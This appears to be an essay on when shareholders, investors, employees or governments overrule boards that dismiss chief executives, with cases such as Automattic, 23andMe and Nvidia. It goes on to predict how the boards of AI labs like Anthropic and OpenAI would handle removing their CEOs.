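Under Delaware law, the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors at any time without giving a reason. The main exception is a board with staggered terms, where the holders normally need cause. Unless the company's charter forbids it, a majority can act by written consent, without calling a meeting or warning the directors. A controlling holder could therefore replace the directors and have the new board reinstate the CEO within a day. Many listed companies forbid written consents, which gives their boards more time.

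A founder can hold a majority of the votes while owning little of the company. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of the shares has

share of votes = 10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

which passes one half once *f* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

When the controlling shareholder is a parent company or a family and the CEO is a hired manager, directors who want to remove the CEO need to persuade only that shareholder, and may not need a coalition. If the CEO is the controlling shareholder, the CEO can overturn the dismissal.

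The attempt to remove the chief executive of Automattic, the software company that owns the publishing service WordPress.com, failed after 33 hours. On 9 September 2026 its four-member board voted to put Matt Mullenweg, the founder and chief executive, on paid leave. Mullenweg voted against, so the motion needed the votes of all three other directors, Ann Dunwoody, Sue Decker and Toni Schneider. In the worked example, when colleagues are only 60% likely to vote for dismissal, a director is more reluctant to do so on a four-member board than on a board of any other size. Roytburg (2026), in *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg*, reports that most of the directors had mentored Mullenweg for years. The three still voted together, and apparently kept their plans from him, since he complained to staff that they had conspired behind his back.

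The directors made the chief financial officer, Mark Davies, interim chief executive. Mullenweg kept his seat on the board, according to 404 Media's *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'*. At first the company told reporters that Davies had the board's full confidence. *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days* (Dina, 2026) reports that, three days after the vote, the company said Mullenweg was chairman and CEO "with full support of the board". By then the three directors who had voted against him were gone, so that board may have consisted of Mullenweg alone.

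*Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg* (Dina, 2026) reports that Decker and Schneider resigned, and that Mullenweg removed Dunwoody and let Davies go. Later that month, Mullenweg named four new directors. One was a science-fiction novelist, and two had founded a social app that shut down after investigators found that nearly all its users were bots.

Neither Mullenweg nor the company has explained what legal power he used. The most likely is his voting power as a shareholder, because he said in 2024 that he controlled 84% of the votes. Some of those votes probably came from shares he didn't own, since investors in Automattic's funding rounds between 2011 and 2021 gave him a proxy, the right to vote on their behalf.

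Dunwoody's removal also suggests that Mullenweg acted as a shareholder, because a director generally cannot remove a colleague. A person familiar with BlackRock's investment in Automattic told Roytburg that they learned of the board's vote from the news. If Mullenweg could already vote BlackRock's shares, he did not need to ask BlackRock. But the same person could not understand how he had reversed the decision, which is odd if BlackRock had signed a proxy that let him do it.

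It is also unclear what the three directors expected, since they presumably knew how many votes he controlled. They may have hoped he would accept a period of leave, and they may also have wanted a record of having acted. In July WP Engine, a rival that was suing the company, had asked a court to penalize Automattic and Mullenweg for failing to preserve messages. Directors can benefit from casting a vote even if they lose. Jiang and colleagues found that directors in China who objected to a proposal that passed anyway were less likely to be punished by regulators later.

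### Directors who owe their seats to a controlling holder

Most directors of a controlled company never get as far as Automattic's did. In their 2017 paper *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue that the usual rules on independence do little at such companies. The controlling holder decides who joins and stays on the board, so a director who wants to keep the seat has good reason to please that holder and little reason to protect other investors. A director who predates the CEO may feel fairly safe at a company without a controlling holder, but a controlling holder can remove any director, regardless of length of service.

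Bebchuk and Hamdani would let public investors choose some of the independent directors, or at least influence whether they stay. These directors would mainly judge matters on which the controlling shareholder's interests conflict with those of other shareholders, such as a deal between the controlling shareholder and the company. The controlling shareholder would still run the business, so the proposal would not help directors dismiss a founder who controls the votes. It could still make them more willing to say no to such a founder.

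The directors of the genetic-testing company 23andMe were in that position in 2024. Anne Wojcicki, its co-founder and chief executive, wanted to buy the company and take it off the stock market. The seven independent directors turned down her first offer and waited for a better one. In September all seven resigned in a public letter, complaining that after months of work they had no fully financed proposal to consider. They said they disagreed with her about the company's direction and, given her voting power, thought it better to leave than to have a long dispute.

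The seven directors were already allied and could have outvoted Wojcicki, the only other director, but they did not hold a vote to dismiss her. She held about 49% of the shareholder votes, slightly too few to remove directors on her own. But directors usually win election by getting more votes than their rivals, and some shareholders never vote, so she would win any contest in which fewer than 98% of the votes were cast.

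Later events fit Bebchuk and Hamdani's argument less well. Wojcicki, for a time the only director, appointed three new independent ones. In March 2025 they rejected her latest offer too, the company filed for bankruptcy, and she resigned as chief executive. A nonprofit she led later bought most of the business for $305 million. The three directors were not compliant even though they owed their seats to her, the controlling shareholder. However, directors of a company about to run out of money have unusually strong legal reasons to be careful.

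### Investors who control the money

Votes give a founder less protection when the company needs cash. Start-ups usually raise money in rounds, a year or two apart, and existing investors can decline to take part in the next one. A company with $12 million in the bank that spends $1 million more each month than it earns will run out in a year at that rate, so it needs investors' support before then. If its board sides with a founder the investors have lost faith in, or dismisses one they admire, nobody may offer new money. The threat to withhold money is weaker when other investors are eager to buy in, or when refusing would wipe out what the investor has already put in.

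For example, Adam Neumann, co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, had enough votes in 2019 to replace the board. But the company had just abandoned a plan to sell shares to the public and was running short of money, and its largest investor wanted him out. He resigned as chief executive that September.

Founders lose the chief executive's job much more often than the heads of large companies do. Noam Wasserman examined 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s in *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). Half of the founders were no longer chief executive when their company was three years old, and fewer than a quarter led it to a stock-market listing. Losing half in three years is equivalent to losing about 21% a year, compared with Jenter and Lewellen's figure of 11.7% for departures of every kind at S&P 1500 companies. Wasserman writes that most founders who gave up the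 job did so under pressure, and that many were shocked when investors insisted they step down.

Meeting investors' goals can hasten a founder's replacement. In an earlier study of 202 internet companies, published in 2003, Wasserman found that founders became more likely to be replaced once they had finished developing the product, and again after each new round of funding. A company with a finished product needs someone who can run sales and finance, and each round gives investors more votes and often another board seat.

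Simple comparisons between companies that replaced their founders and those that didn't cannot easily show whether replacement helps, because investors are more likely to step in when a company is struggling. Suppose healthy start-ups succeed 40% of the time, while struggling ones succeed 10% of the time under the founder and 20% under a new chief executive. If investors replace founders only at the struggling companies, those companies will succeed half as often as the rest, even though replacement doubled their chances.

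*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), by Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, examines how replacing a founder affects a startup's performance. It uses changes that 14 US states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to join a rival. Where courts enforce these agreements strictly, investors have more difficulty hiring an experienced outside executive to replace a founder. Companies that replaced a founder did worse in the raw data, but they did better when Ewens and Marx used only the differences in replacement that came from the legal changes.

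The method assumes that the laws affect start-ups only through the supply of new executives. But the laws also affect how easily a start-up can hire engineers and how easily rivals can hire them away, either of which could change the start-up's performance. The finding also applies mainly to companies where the supply of candidates determined whether the founder was replaced, and provides little evidence about founders whom no investor would consider replacing.

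In *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020), Ewens and Nadya Malenko tracked who holds the board seats as a start-up grows. At first, founders and their colleagues control the typical board. After the second round of funding, it typically gains an independent director, and neither founders nor investors have a majority without that director's vote. Later, investors take control.

On a board with two founders, two investors and one independent director, the independent director has the deciding vote on the chief executive if the founders vote one way and the investors the other. A director who knows this need not fear ending up in the minority, but has nobody to share the blame with. Founders and investors often have to agree on who the independent director is, so the side that loses the vote cannot easily replace them. The director may still lean towards the investors, who sit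 on many boards and can recommend people for seats elsewhere, whereas most founders have only one company.

Investors seem to value start-ups less when founders keep control. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, a 2017 study of 6,130 American start-ups, Wasserman recorded whether the founder was still chief executive and whether the founder still controlled the board. Each form of control was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. Founders of companies that needed little outside money may have kept control because nobody could demand it, and such companies may also have grown more slowly. The figures are therefore better evidence that founders give up control to raise money than that founder control harms companies.

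### Employees who threaten to leave

Employees have no vote on the chief executive at most American companies, but they can threaten to quit, and a company may be worth very little without its staff. Signing a letter that threatens to quit is easier than quitting, so directors have to guess how many signatories would leave. The threat is most credible when another employer has offered to hire everyone, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023. Employees who own shares may also sign because they expect the share price to fall without the CEO, whatever they think of the CEO's conduct. If colleagues can see who has signed, some people will add their names to avoid standing out, so a long list can overstate support, as a unanimous board vote can.

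The board of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, has twice dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas as chief executive. The first dismissal, in June 2014, came during a feud between two branches of the family that owned the company. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, and customers stayed away. In late August the rival branch sold Demoulas its 50.5% of the shares for more than $1.5 billion, and he returned. The employees had no power to reinstate him, but they reduced the company's value so much that the rival branch, which controlled it, preferred to sell.

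In September 2025 the board dismissed Demoulas again. This time his sisters, who together held about 60% of the shares, supported the directors, and employees did not repeat their 2014 walkout. An employee revolt seems to depend as much on timing and organization as on the CEO's popularity.

Earlier departures can also determine which employees are left to protest. According to Roytburg, 159 people had left Automattic because of Mullenweg's fight with WP Engine. Those who remained when the board voted to put him on leave were presumably more likely to support him, or at least tolerate him.

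### Chief executives thought irreplaceable

Some chief executives are hard to dismiss although they control few votes. In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023), Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel argue that such a CEO's power comes from a widespread belief that nobody else could make the company worth as much. Directors who share this belief will not want to dismiss the CEO, and the others still have to face shareholders who hold it. A board would normally turn to shareholders for support against an overbearing CEO. This power can disappear quickly. Three bad years may end it, whereas a founder with a majority of the votes would keep control of the vote.

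OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. On 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new initial board. Adam D'Angelo was the only member of the previous board to remain on it.

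Employees and admirers acted first. By 15 November more than 150,000 people had signed an open letter asking for Huang's return, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). The organizers said that over 7,500 of them worked at Nvidia, though nobody could verify the signatures. The number of supposed employees later rose to 10,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026). Internal correspondence seen by Wired, which Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) quotes, is firmer evidence that some staff wanted him back. But Jones ruled out a return two days after the letter had passed 150,000 names, so the letter alone was not enough to bring Huang back.

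Investors then sold heavily in the week of Jones's statement. When the company announced Huang's return, the shares rose by about 34% by midday. Investors probably valued his presence at more than that, because some of them must already have thought he might come back. If the earlier price reflected a 25% chance of his return, the rise implies that they thought Nvidia was worth about 51% more with him than without him. But part of the rise may have been relief that the government had no objection.

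The government's role is the hardest to establish. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) recounts that President Trump publicly called for Huang's return on 22 November, the day before the announcement. Trump afterwards took credit for convincing the board. Nvidia said its directors had received "input from senior levels" of the government and were therefore confident that reinstating Huang posed no risk to national security. It did not say who had spoken to whom, or when. It also said the directors had held a series of discussions with Huang and were satisfied with his candor. Those talks probably began before Trump's post, although officials may have been in touch privately for longer.

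Nvidia has more reason than most companies to listen to the government, which controls its exports of advanced chips to China and was investigating the company at the time. Still, the directors could have voted the same way without feeling threatened. If their main worry was espionage, the officials who raised it were also best placed to settle it, and an assurance from them would have removed the reason for keeping Huang out.

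In CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026), a governance expert accuses the directors of a "lack of courage". That may be fair, but directors have some reason to reconsider if they learn from a collapsing share price that investors value the CEO far more than the board had assumed. A share price is a much poorer guide to whether a CEO is a security risk or should face consequences for his conduct, because shareholders can profit from keeping him either way.

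The Nvidia directors also kept more power than Automattic's did. Jones stayed on as chair, and a committee of independent directors is still investigating the attempt by foreign intelligence to target Huang. The board has set up another committee to oversee export controls and national security, and is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to independent directors. A board that has to take back its chief executive may be able to set terms if nobody has the votes to replace the directors immediately.

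### How often boards are overruled

The events at Automattic, 23andMe and Nvidia are well known because they were extraordinary, so they don't show how often anyone overrules a board. Gentry and colleagues counted 1,023 CEO dismissals at S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2018. If 20 of those CEOs had returned within a month, 2% of the dismissals would have been reversed, and most people who follow business news could probably name several of the 20 but very few of the other 1,003.

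The three cases are different kinds of event. Automattic's board put its CEO on leave and lost. At 23andMe the directors gave up without a vote. Huang resigned. If the directors did not pressure him to, they reversed their position on his return but never reversed a dismissal. Researchers could also miss a quick reversal, because a database that records who runs each company at the end of the year would show Mullenweg in charge of Automattic in both 2025 and 2026.

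Counting reversals would also understate the power of controlling holders, because directors who expect to be overruled rarely try to dismiss the CEO. Suppose 100 boards want to dismiss their CEOs, and 50 of those CEOs control the shareholder vote. Two of those 50 boards go ahead, and both CEOs return. Of the other 50 boards, 40 dismiss the CEO, and those dismissals stand. Only two of the 42 dismissals (about 5%) are reversed, although half of the 100 CEOs had the votes to reverse one.

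## What the research predicts for the boards of AI labs

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems tend to have small boards and a founder as chief executive. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a body with a public mission also chooses most or all of the directors. Hardly any research covers boards like these, so the findings support only conditional predictions. A prediction deserves high confidence if it follows almost mechanically from who holds the votes, moderate confidence if theory and data agree, and low confidence if another explanation fits the evidence about as well.

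### Who elects the directors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, priced its initial public offering on 18 November 2026 and closed the sale two days later (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who chooses the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of them. The seven co-founders jointly own a company whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust fills four of the seven seats and the general vote fills the other three.

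A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company. The Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Elon Musk's lab, xAI, has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, leads the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. According to press reports in 2025, her vote on its board outweighs those of all the other directors combined.

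| Lab | Board seats | Who elects and removes directors | Votes needed to remove the CEO | Who could override the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven, one of them empty in October 2026 | The Trust for four seats, the founders' 50.1% for three | Four | The Trust, or possibly the founders and employees together |
| OpenAI's commercial company | Seven at the end of 2025 | The Foundation | Four of seven | The Foundation |
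| xAI | SpaceX's board oversees it | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk held most of the votes before the merger | A majority of SpaceX's directors | Musk, if he still holds most of the votes |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not public | Shareholders, with extra votes for the founders | Impossible without Murati's own vote | Murati |

The vote counts assume that every director attends and that the companies follow the usual Delaware rules. OpenAI's board may have grown since 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, but he is only a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

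If the chief executive of xAI or Thinking Machines Lab holds a majority of the votes and wants to stay, a dismissal will very likely fail or last only days, as at Automattic. The directors presumably know this, so they will probably never vote to dismiss.

### Counting to four at Anthropic

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held Anthropic's board seats on 7 October 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held one, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, held another. Investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

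The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston dates the Trust's majority on the board to 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. It ended about a month later, when Kreps's departure left the Trust with three of six directors. The empty seat matters more for a dismissal than it might seem. Suppose that both Amodeis would vote against removing Dario Amodei, and that each of the other directors independently has an 80% chance of voting for it.

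| Seats filled | Chance of dismissal if both Amodeis attend | Chance if neither attends |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 41% (all four others must agree) | 82% (three of four) |
| Seven | 74% (four of five) | 94% (three of five) |

The empty seat also makes each director more cautious. Under the formula from the earlier voting example, a director on a full board who is certain that the CEO is bad would risk a penalty of up to 2.27 times the loss from keeping a bad CEO. With the seat empty, the same director would risk a penalty of only up to 1.05 times that loss.

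The right-hand column is less useful to a coalition than it looks, because the Amodeis are directors and can attend any formal meeting. A quorum also usually requires a majority of all the seats, including empty ones. If the Amodeis stayed away, the three directors whom the Trust has elected could not hold a meeting without Razavi, although they could outvote her if she attended. If the fourth seat were filled, the Trust's directors would be a quorum by themselves.

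In loops' account, the chief executive breaks ties on the board unless he has a conflict of interest, a rule from the charter in force before the offering. The rule would hardly affect a vote on his own job, because that looks like a clear conflict and a tie defeats a motion to dismiss him anyway. It could matter more earlier, if the board split three to three over whether to commission an investigation. He might not count as having a conflict then, in which case his vote would settle the matter.

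Because Anthropic's chair is the chief executive's sister, Hastings is the obvious person for directors to take their doubts to. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, identifies him as the lead independent director. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some governance rules, but its independent directors must still meet alone, where they could raise such doubts with Hastings.

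If the fourth Trust seat stays empty, Anthropic's directors are less likely to attempt a dismissal than they would be on a full board. Confidence in this prediction is moderate because, although the arithmetic is sound, nobody has measured how one more seat changes directors' behaviour on a board of six or seven.

As OpenAI's commercial board stood at the end of 2025, four of the six directors other than Sam Altman could vote to remove him. Adding an eighth director would make removal harder by raising the number to five of seven. Directors can also stop a model they think dangerous through the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Stokel-Walker reports can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Directors who object to one model, and not to Altman's conduct in general, will probably use the committee first. Confidence in this prediction is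 low because no research compares the two routes.

### Co-option when someone else picks the directors

Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the CEO took office, is high at both labs. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding in 2021. Of the six directors in October 2026, all but the two Amodeis joined later, so co-option was 4/6, or 0.67. Filling the empty seat will raise it to 5/7, or 0.71. Excluding the two Amodeis, who co-founded the company, co-option is 1.

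The Trust chose three of those four later arrivals, so the measure counts them as the CEO's appointees even though he had no power to appoint them. The same thing happens at any company whose founder is still CEO. As the original directors retire, co-option on a seven-seat board rises to 6/7, or 0.86, no matter who picks the replacements. It goes no higher only because the founder holds the seventh seat.

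Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. On the seven-member board of late 2025, only he and Adam D'Angelo had been directors before then, so the share of directors who joined after he took the job was 5/7, or 0.71. The share rises to 0.86 if Altman's return to the board in March 2024 counts as a new appointment. Any directors added since late 2025 will have raised it further.

At large American companies, the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office averages 0.47. The estimates by Coles and colleagues imply that a board at 0.71 responds only about half as strongly to poor returns as an average one. Applying these estimates directly to Anthropic would be a mistake, because the share there reveals so little about who chose the directors. Applying them to OpenAI is not much safer, since most of the newcomers there joined because the previous board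 had collapsed.

It helps more to ask who can deny a director another term. Ma and Khanna found that Chinese directors dissented more after the chair who had appointed them left, which suggests that directors feel loyal to whoever gave them the seat. At Anthropic, the Trust appoints most directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so choosing directors is their main source of power.

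The trustees could remove a chief executive in two steps, first replacing directors who would not act and then leaving the new ones to vote. With four of the five trustee posts filled, three trustees would be enough to begin. The trustees own no shares, and the chief executive cannot dismiss them. But Zinner notes that one of the four board seats the Trust fills requires additional approval. If that approval were refused, the Trust would have chosen only three directors, one short of the four votes needed to remove the chief executive.

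If most of the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei, their directors will probably either follow them or lose their seats. This prediction warrants moderate confidence because it depends mainly on the Trust's legal powers and only partly on the Chinese evidence. It is less certain what a director would do about doubts that the trustees do not share. The CEO cannot keep that director off the next slate, so the director can speak more freely than most, but might still stay silent to avoid disappointing the trustees.

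The founders also have some influence over the trustees. Stokel-Walker reports that the founders helped select the first trustees. Trustees now choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms, but they must give notice to the board's nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Receiving notice doesn't give the committee a veto, but American CEOs have long influenced appointments through much less formal means.

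OpenAI has no comparable outside body. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so a director who voted against Altman would be judged largely by colleagues who took part in the same vote. A majority is very secure because it can keep itself in office, but a lone dissenter is less secure than at Anthropic. So if only one or two of OpenAI's directors come to doubt Altman, they are more likely to leave quietly than to force a vote. Confidence is low, since directors resign quietly almost everywhere.

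### Family, future jobs and reputation

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, sits on its board with his sister Daniela, who is also his second in command. This is a closer tie than any that researchers have studied, such as a shared university or club. If the board divides over him, she will almost certainly be among the last to vote against him. No study covers siblings, but confidence in this prediction is high because both family and career give her reason to support him. He would probably also learn of anything a coalition said in front of her.

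Friendship is harder to trace among the trustees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The trustees have no shares to protect, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has some reason to stay on good terms with the people who run it. Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee with no financial interest in the company today may gain one later, though it does not show that he was a gentler overseer while he served.

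Research on reputation is mixed on how willing the Trust's chosen directors would be to dissent. Jiang and colleagues found that in China, directors who headed other companies were the least likely to dissent, which would make Narasimhan a cautious ally. Westphal and Khanna found that high-status directors suffered least when they crossed other executives, and all three of the Trust's directors are prominent. They also do not depend on Anthropic's public shareholders for their seats, so the loss of votes that von Meyerinck and colleagues found would mostly affect them at other companies. That loss averaged about one percentage point.

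Timing may matter more than status. Shareholders punished directors mainly for dismissals that came after a long period of failure. Liddell and Narasimhan joined in 2026 and could act in the next year or two without explaining why they had waited. If safety problems accumulate and the board does nothing for several years, directors will find it easier each year to keep delaying. Confidence in this prediction is low because the study compared kinds of dismissal and did not follow directors as they put one off.

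OpenAI's directors have a more vivid reason to hesitate, because most of the people who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days, even though they had won the vote. If the current directors decide to act against him, they will probably secure the support of senior staff and the largest investors first. That would make the dismissal more likely to succeed but much harder to keep secret. Confidence in this prediction is low because it depends on what people have learned from a single event.

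Ding and colleagues found that directors in China became twice as likely to dissent after the authorities punished someone they knew. If a government starts to penalize the directors of AI companies personally for safety failures, directors elsewhere in the industry will probably object more often. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, but it is low that they would go as far as dismissing a CEO, because most of the extra dissent in China was about individual proposals.

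### Who could reverse a dismissal

If all four votes against Dario Amodei came from directors elected by the Trust, the founders could not undo the decision alone, because their 50.1% lets them fill only the other three seats. Confidence in this is high as long as the Trust continues to support its directors.

While the fourth seat is empty, however, the coalition needs Razavi, whose seat the founders now control. They could replace her with someone loyal to the CEO, which would split the board three to three and leave neither side able to act. A coalition is unlikely to last if it depends on a director whom the CEO's allies can remove.

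The founders would also have to agree among themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if a majority of them cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among the public's shares. Four of the seven co-founders make a majority, so the two Amodeis would need two others. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. A dismissal that led most of the founders to quit could therefore destroy the founders' voting power.

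Employees have a formal role too, through a class of shares that votes on a few matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, Anthropic's staff could use their votes to help bring back a dismissed chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 by threatening to leave. A dismissed chief executive will probably return if most founders and most employees back him, but the dismissal will probably stand if the founders split. Confidence is moderate in the first prediction and low in the second, because employees could threaten to leave even if the founders split.

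Investors have less power over Anthropic than over most young companies. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale of shares, and that about $70.7 billion of its commitments, mainly for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. The company could survive for a while without new money. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the stock, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. They and other suppliers have contractual rights over financing and delivery, which could matter in a crisis. Zinner found no sign that any supplier has used such rights to pressure the company.

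At OpenAI, the Foundation has the legal power to override the commercial board, but the two boards overlap so much that it would rarely want to. The staff are more likely to force the board to reverse a decision. If most of them again threatened to leave for a single employer that could hire them all, the board would probably give way (moderate confidence). Such an employer would be harder to find than in 2023, because OpenAI now has thousands of employees, more than most rivals could hire in a weekend.

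Legal scholars disagree about how well such structures would hold up. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangement is among the most interesting governance experiments he has seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. Several parties would have to agree to change it, which makes the rules sturdy but does not ensure that the trustees will be brave. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks OpenAI's settlement with California protects the mission better than earlier plans, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants. But she worries that directors who sit on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

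*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, is more pessimistic. Fortune (2026), which discusses the paper, counts only three companies that have ever let guardians of a mission override investors inside a for-profit business. One such arrangement ended in failure, OpenAI's broke down once, and the third is Anthropic's. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has accused its parent, Unilever, of dismissing the brand's chief executive for supporting its political activism. Guardians may therefore be able to speak for a mission while someone else decides who is chief executive.

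An older post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the Trust has to act against people with enormous incentives, and that after OpenAI's experience it is unwise to assume the Trust's real power matches its power on paper. The Trust has since gained its right to a majority of the board, which answers part of the objection. The rest stands because the Trust has not yet used that majority against the founders in any public dispute.

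### OpenAI in 2023 as a test

OpenAI's board had six directors when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, according to Fan and Nguyen in a Harvard law journal. Altman, company president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. An independent review later found that a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety, had prompted the decision.

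Several findings pointed towards a dismissal. Of the six directors, only Toner had joined after Altman became chief executive, so co-option was 1/6, or 0.17, far below the average for large companies. No shareholder could replace the directors. The board had also shrunk from nine members at the start of 2023 to six, after Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left. Their departures reduced the number of votes needed for a dismissal from five to four, and the opponents had four.

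Other findings would have made Altman's dismissal look unlikely. The company was growing extraordinarily fast, so by almost all research on dismissal, his risk was close to the minimum. Six is also one of the harder board sizes for removing a CEO who has a vote. Brockman was likely to support Altman, so each of the other four directors needed all three of the others to vote for removal. If each director had thought the others were each 60% likely to follow through, the formula would have justified risking a penalty of at most 0.28 times the loss from keeping a bad CEO. At 80%, the limit would have been 1.05 times that loss, so the four must have been fairly sure of one another.

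Sutskever's later testimony closely matches what the theory of coalitions predicts a director with doubts will do. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

The case for predicting that the dismissal would be reversed is stronger, at least in hindsight. Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave credible, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival. Investors wanted Altman back, and OpenAI needed their money. The directors had not prepared the employees or the investors for the dismissal, and Murati, whom they had named interim chief executive, signed the employees' letter.

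The findings do not explain why Sutskever changed sides. He voted to dismiss Altman on the Friday. By the Monday he had said publicly that he regretted it and had signed the letter calling for the board to resign. Studies of defection compare directors by features such as age, tenure, friendships and who appointed them, and none of these had changed for Sutskever over the weekend. As an inside director with a career at the company, he should have been the least likely of the four to join the coalition, though also the most exposed once it ran into trouble.

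Sutskever may have switched sides because he learned that nearly all of OpenAI's employees would leave if Altman was replaced. Replacing Altman would then harm the company far more than keeping him, and a director who cared about OpenAI would reasonably change his mind. He may instead have followed the people he worked with every day, or backed Altman because he expected him to win. These explanations predict different behaviour in other cases, but here each is consistent with his signing the employees' letter.

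Sutskever's defection also affected the vote less than its fame suggests. Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining seats and could have held out. They gave way because nearly all the company's employees were about to leave. A theory based only on how directors count each other's votes would have predicted that the dismissal would stand.

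None of this can confirm the predictions, because anyone who lists the factors today knows the outcome and could have explained Altman's survival just as easily by the company's growth and the even number of seats. The case is useful mainly for showing which forces were large, since the staff and investors overturned the directors' decision within days.

### Where the evidence carries over badly

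Research on dismissal measures performance by profits and share prices, and neither is a good guide to whether an AI system is safe. A lab can have its best quarter just as its engineers discover something alarming. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, about 45% more than in the previous quarter, but calls that growth disappointing. Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to $88.91 in their first two days of trading.

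Good public news can also silence directors who have private doubts, as in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model. The model assumes that the news is informative, but strong sales may have much the same effect even if they reveal nothing about a safety failure, because directors know that staff and investors are content.

If a serious safety failure is known only inside a lab while its revenue is rising, the board will probably keep the chief executive, even if several directors have doubts. If the failure becomes public and clearly casts doubt on the CEO's honesty, directors will find it much easier to act together, as they did in Lorsch's accounting case once a memorandum surfaced. Confidence in both predictions is moderate. The outcome is harder to predict when a public failure looks like bad luck or like something every lab has suffered.

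Some directors may also know more about safety than others. According to KSL, Liddell and Narasimhan are the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee. They will presumably hear of technical problems first and in most detail, but they have only two of the four votes needed for a dismissal. Other directors would have to trust their judgment on a subject that outsiders find hard to check. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, which would make it more likely to notice dishonesty than a subtle technical risk.

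Most studies assume that directors want more board seats or the approval of shareholders and other executives. Directors who joined a lab's board for its mission, such as guarding against a catastrophe, may care more about what safety researchers, officials or later generations think of them. That could make them quicker to act, because they would be deeply ashamed of having done nothing. It could equally make them slower. If they believe that rival labs are more reckless, they may keep a flawed chief executive for fear of giving those rivals the lead.

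Most studies cover hired managers at listed companies, whose boards are larger than those of AI labs. The founders in Wasserman's start-ups lost the top job far more often than those managers do, but they seldom had as many votes as the founders of AI labs. Neither group is a close match, and a forecast would start from a very different base rate depending on which group it used.

There are also very few labs. If each of the four in the table dismissed its chief executive at the rate found in large companies, about 3.6% a year, there would be roughly one dismissal every seven years.
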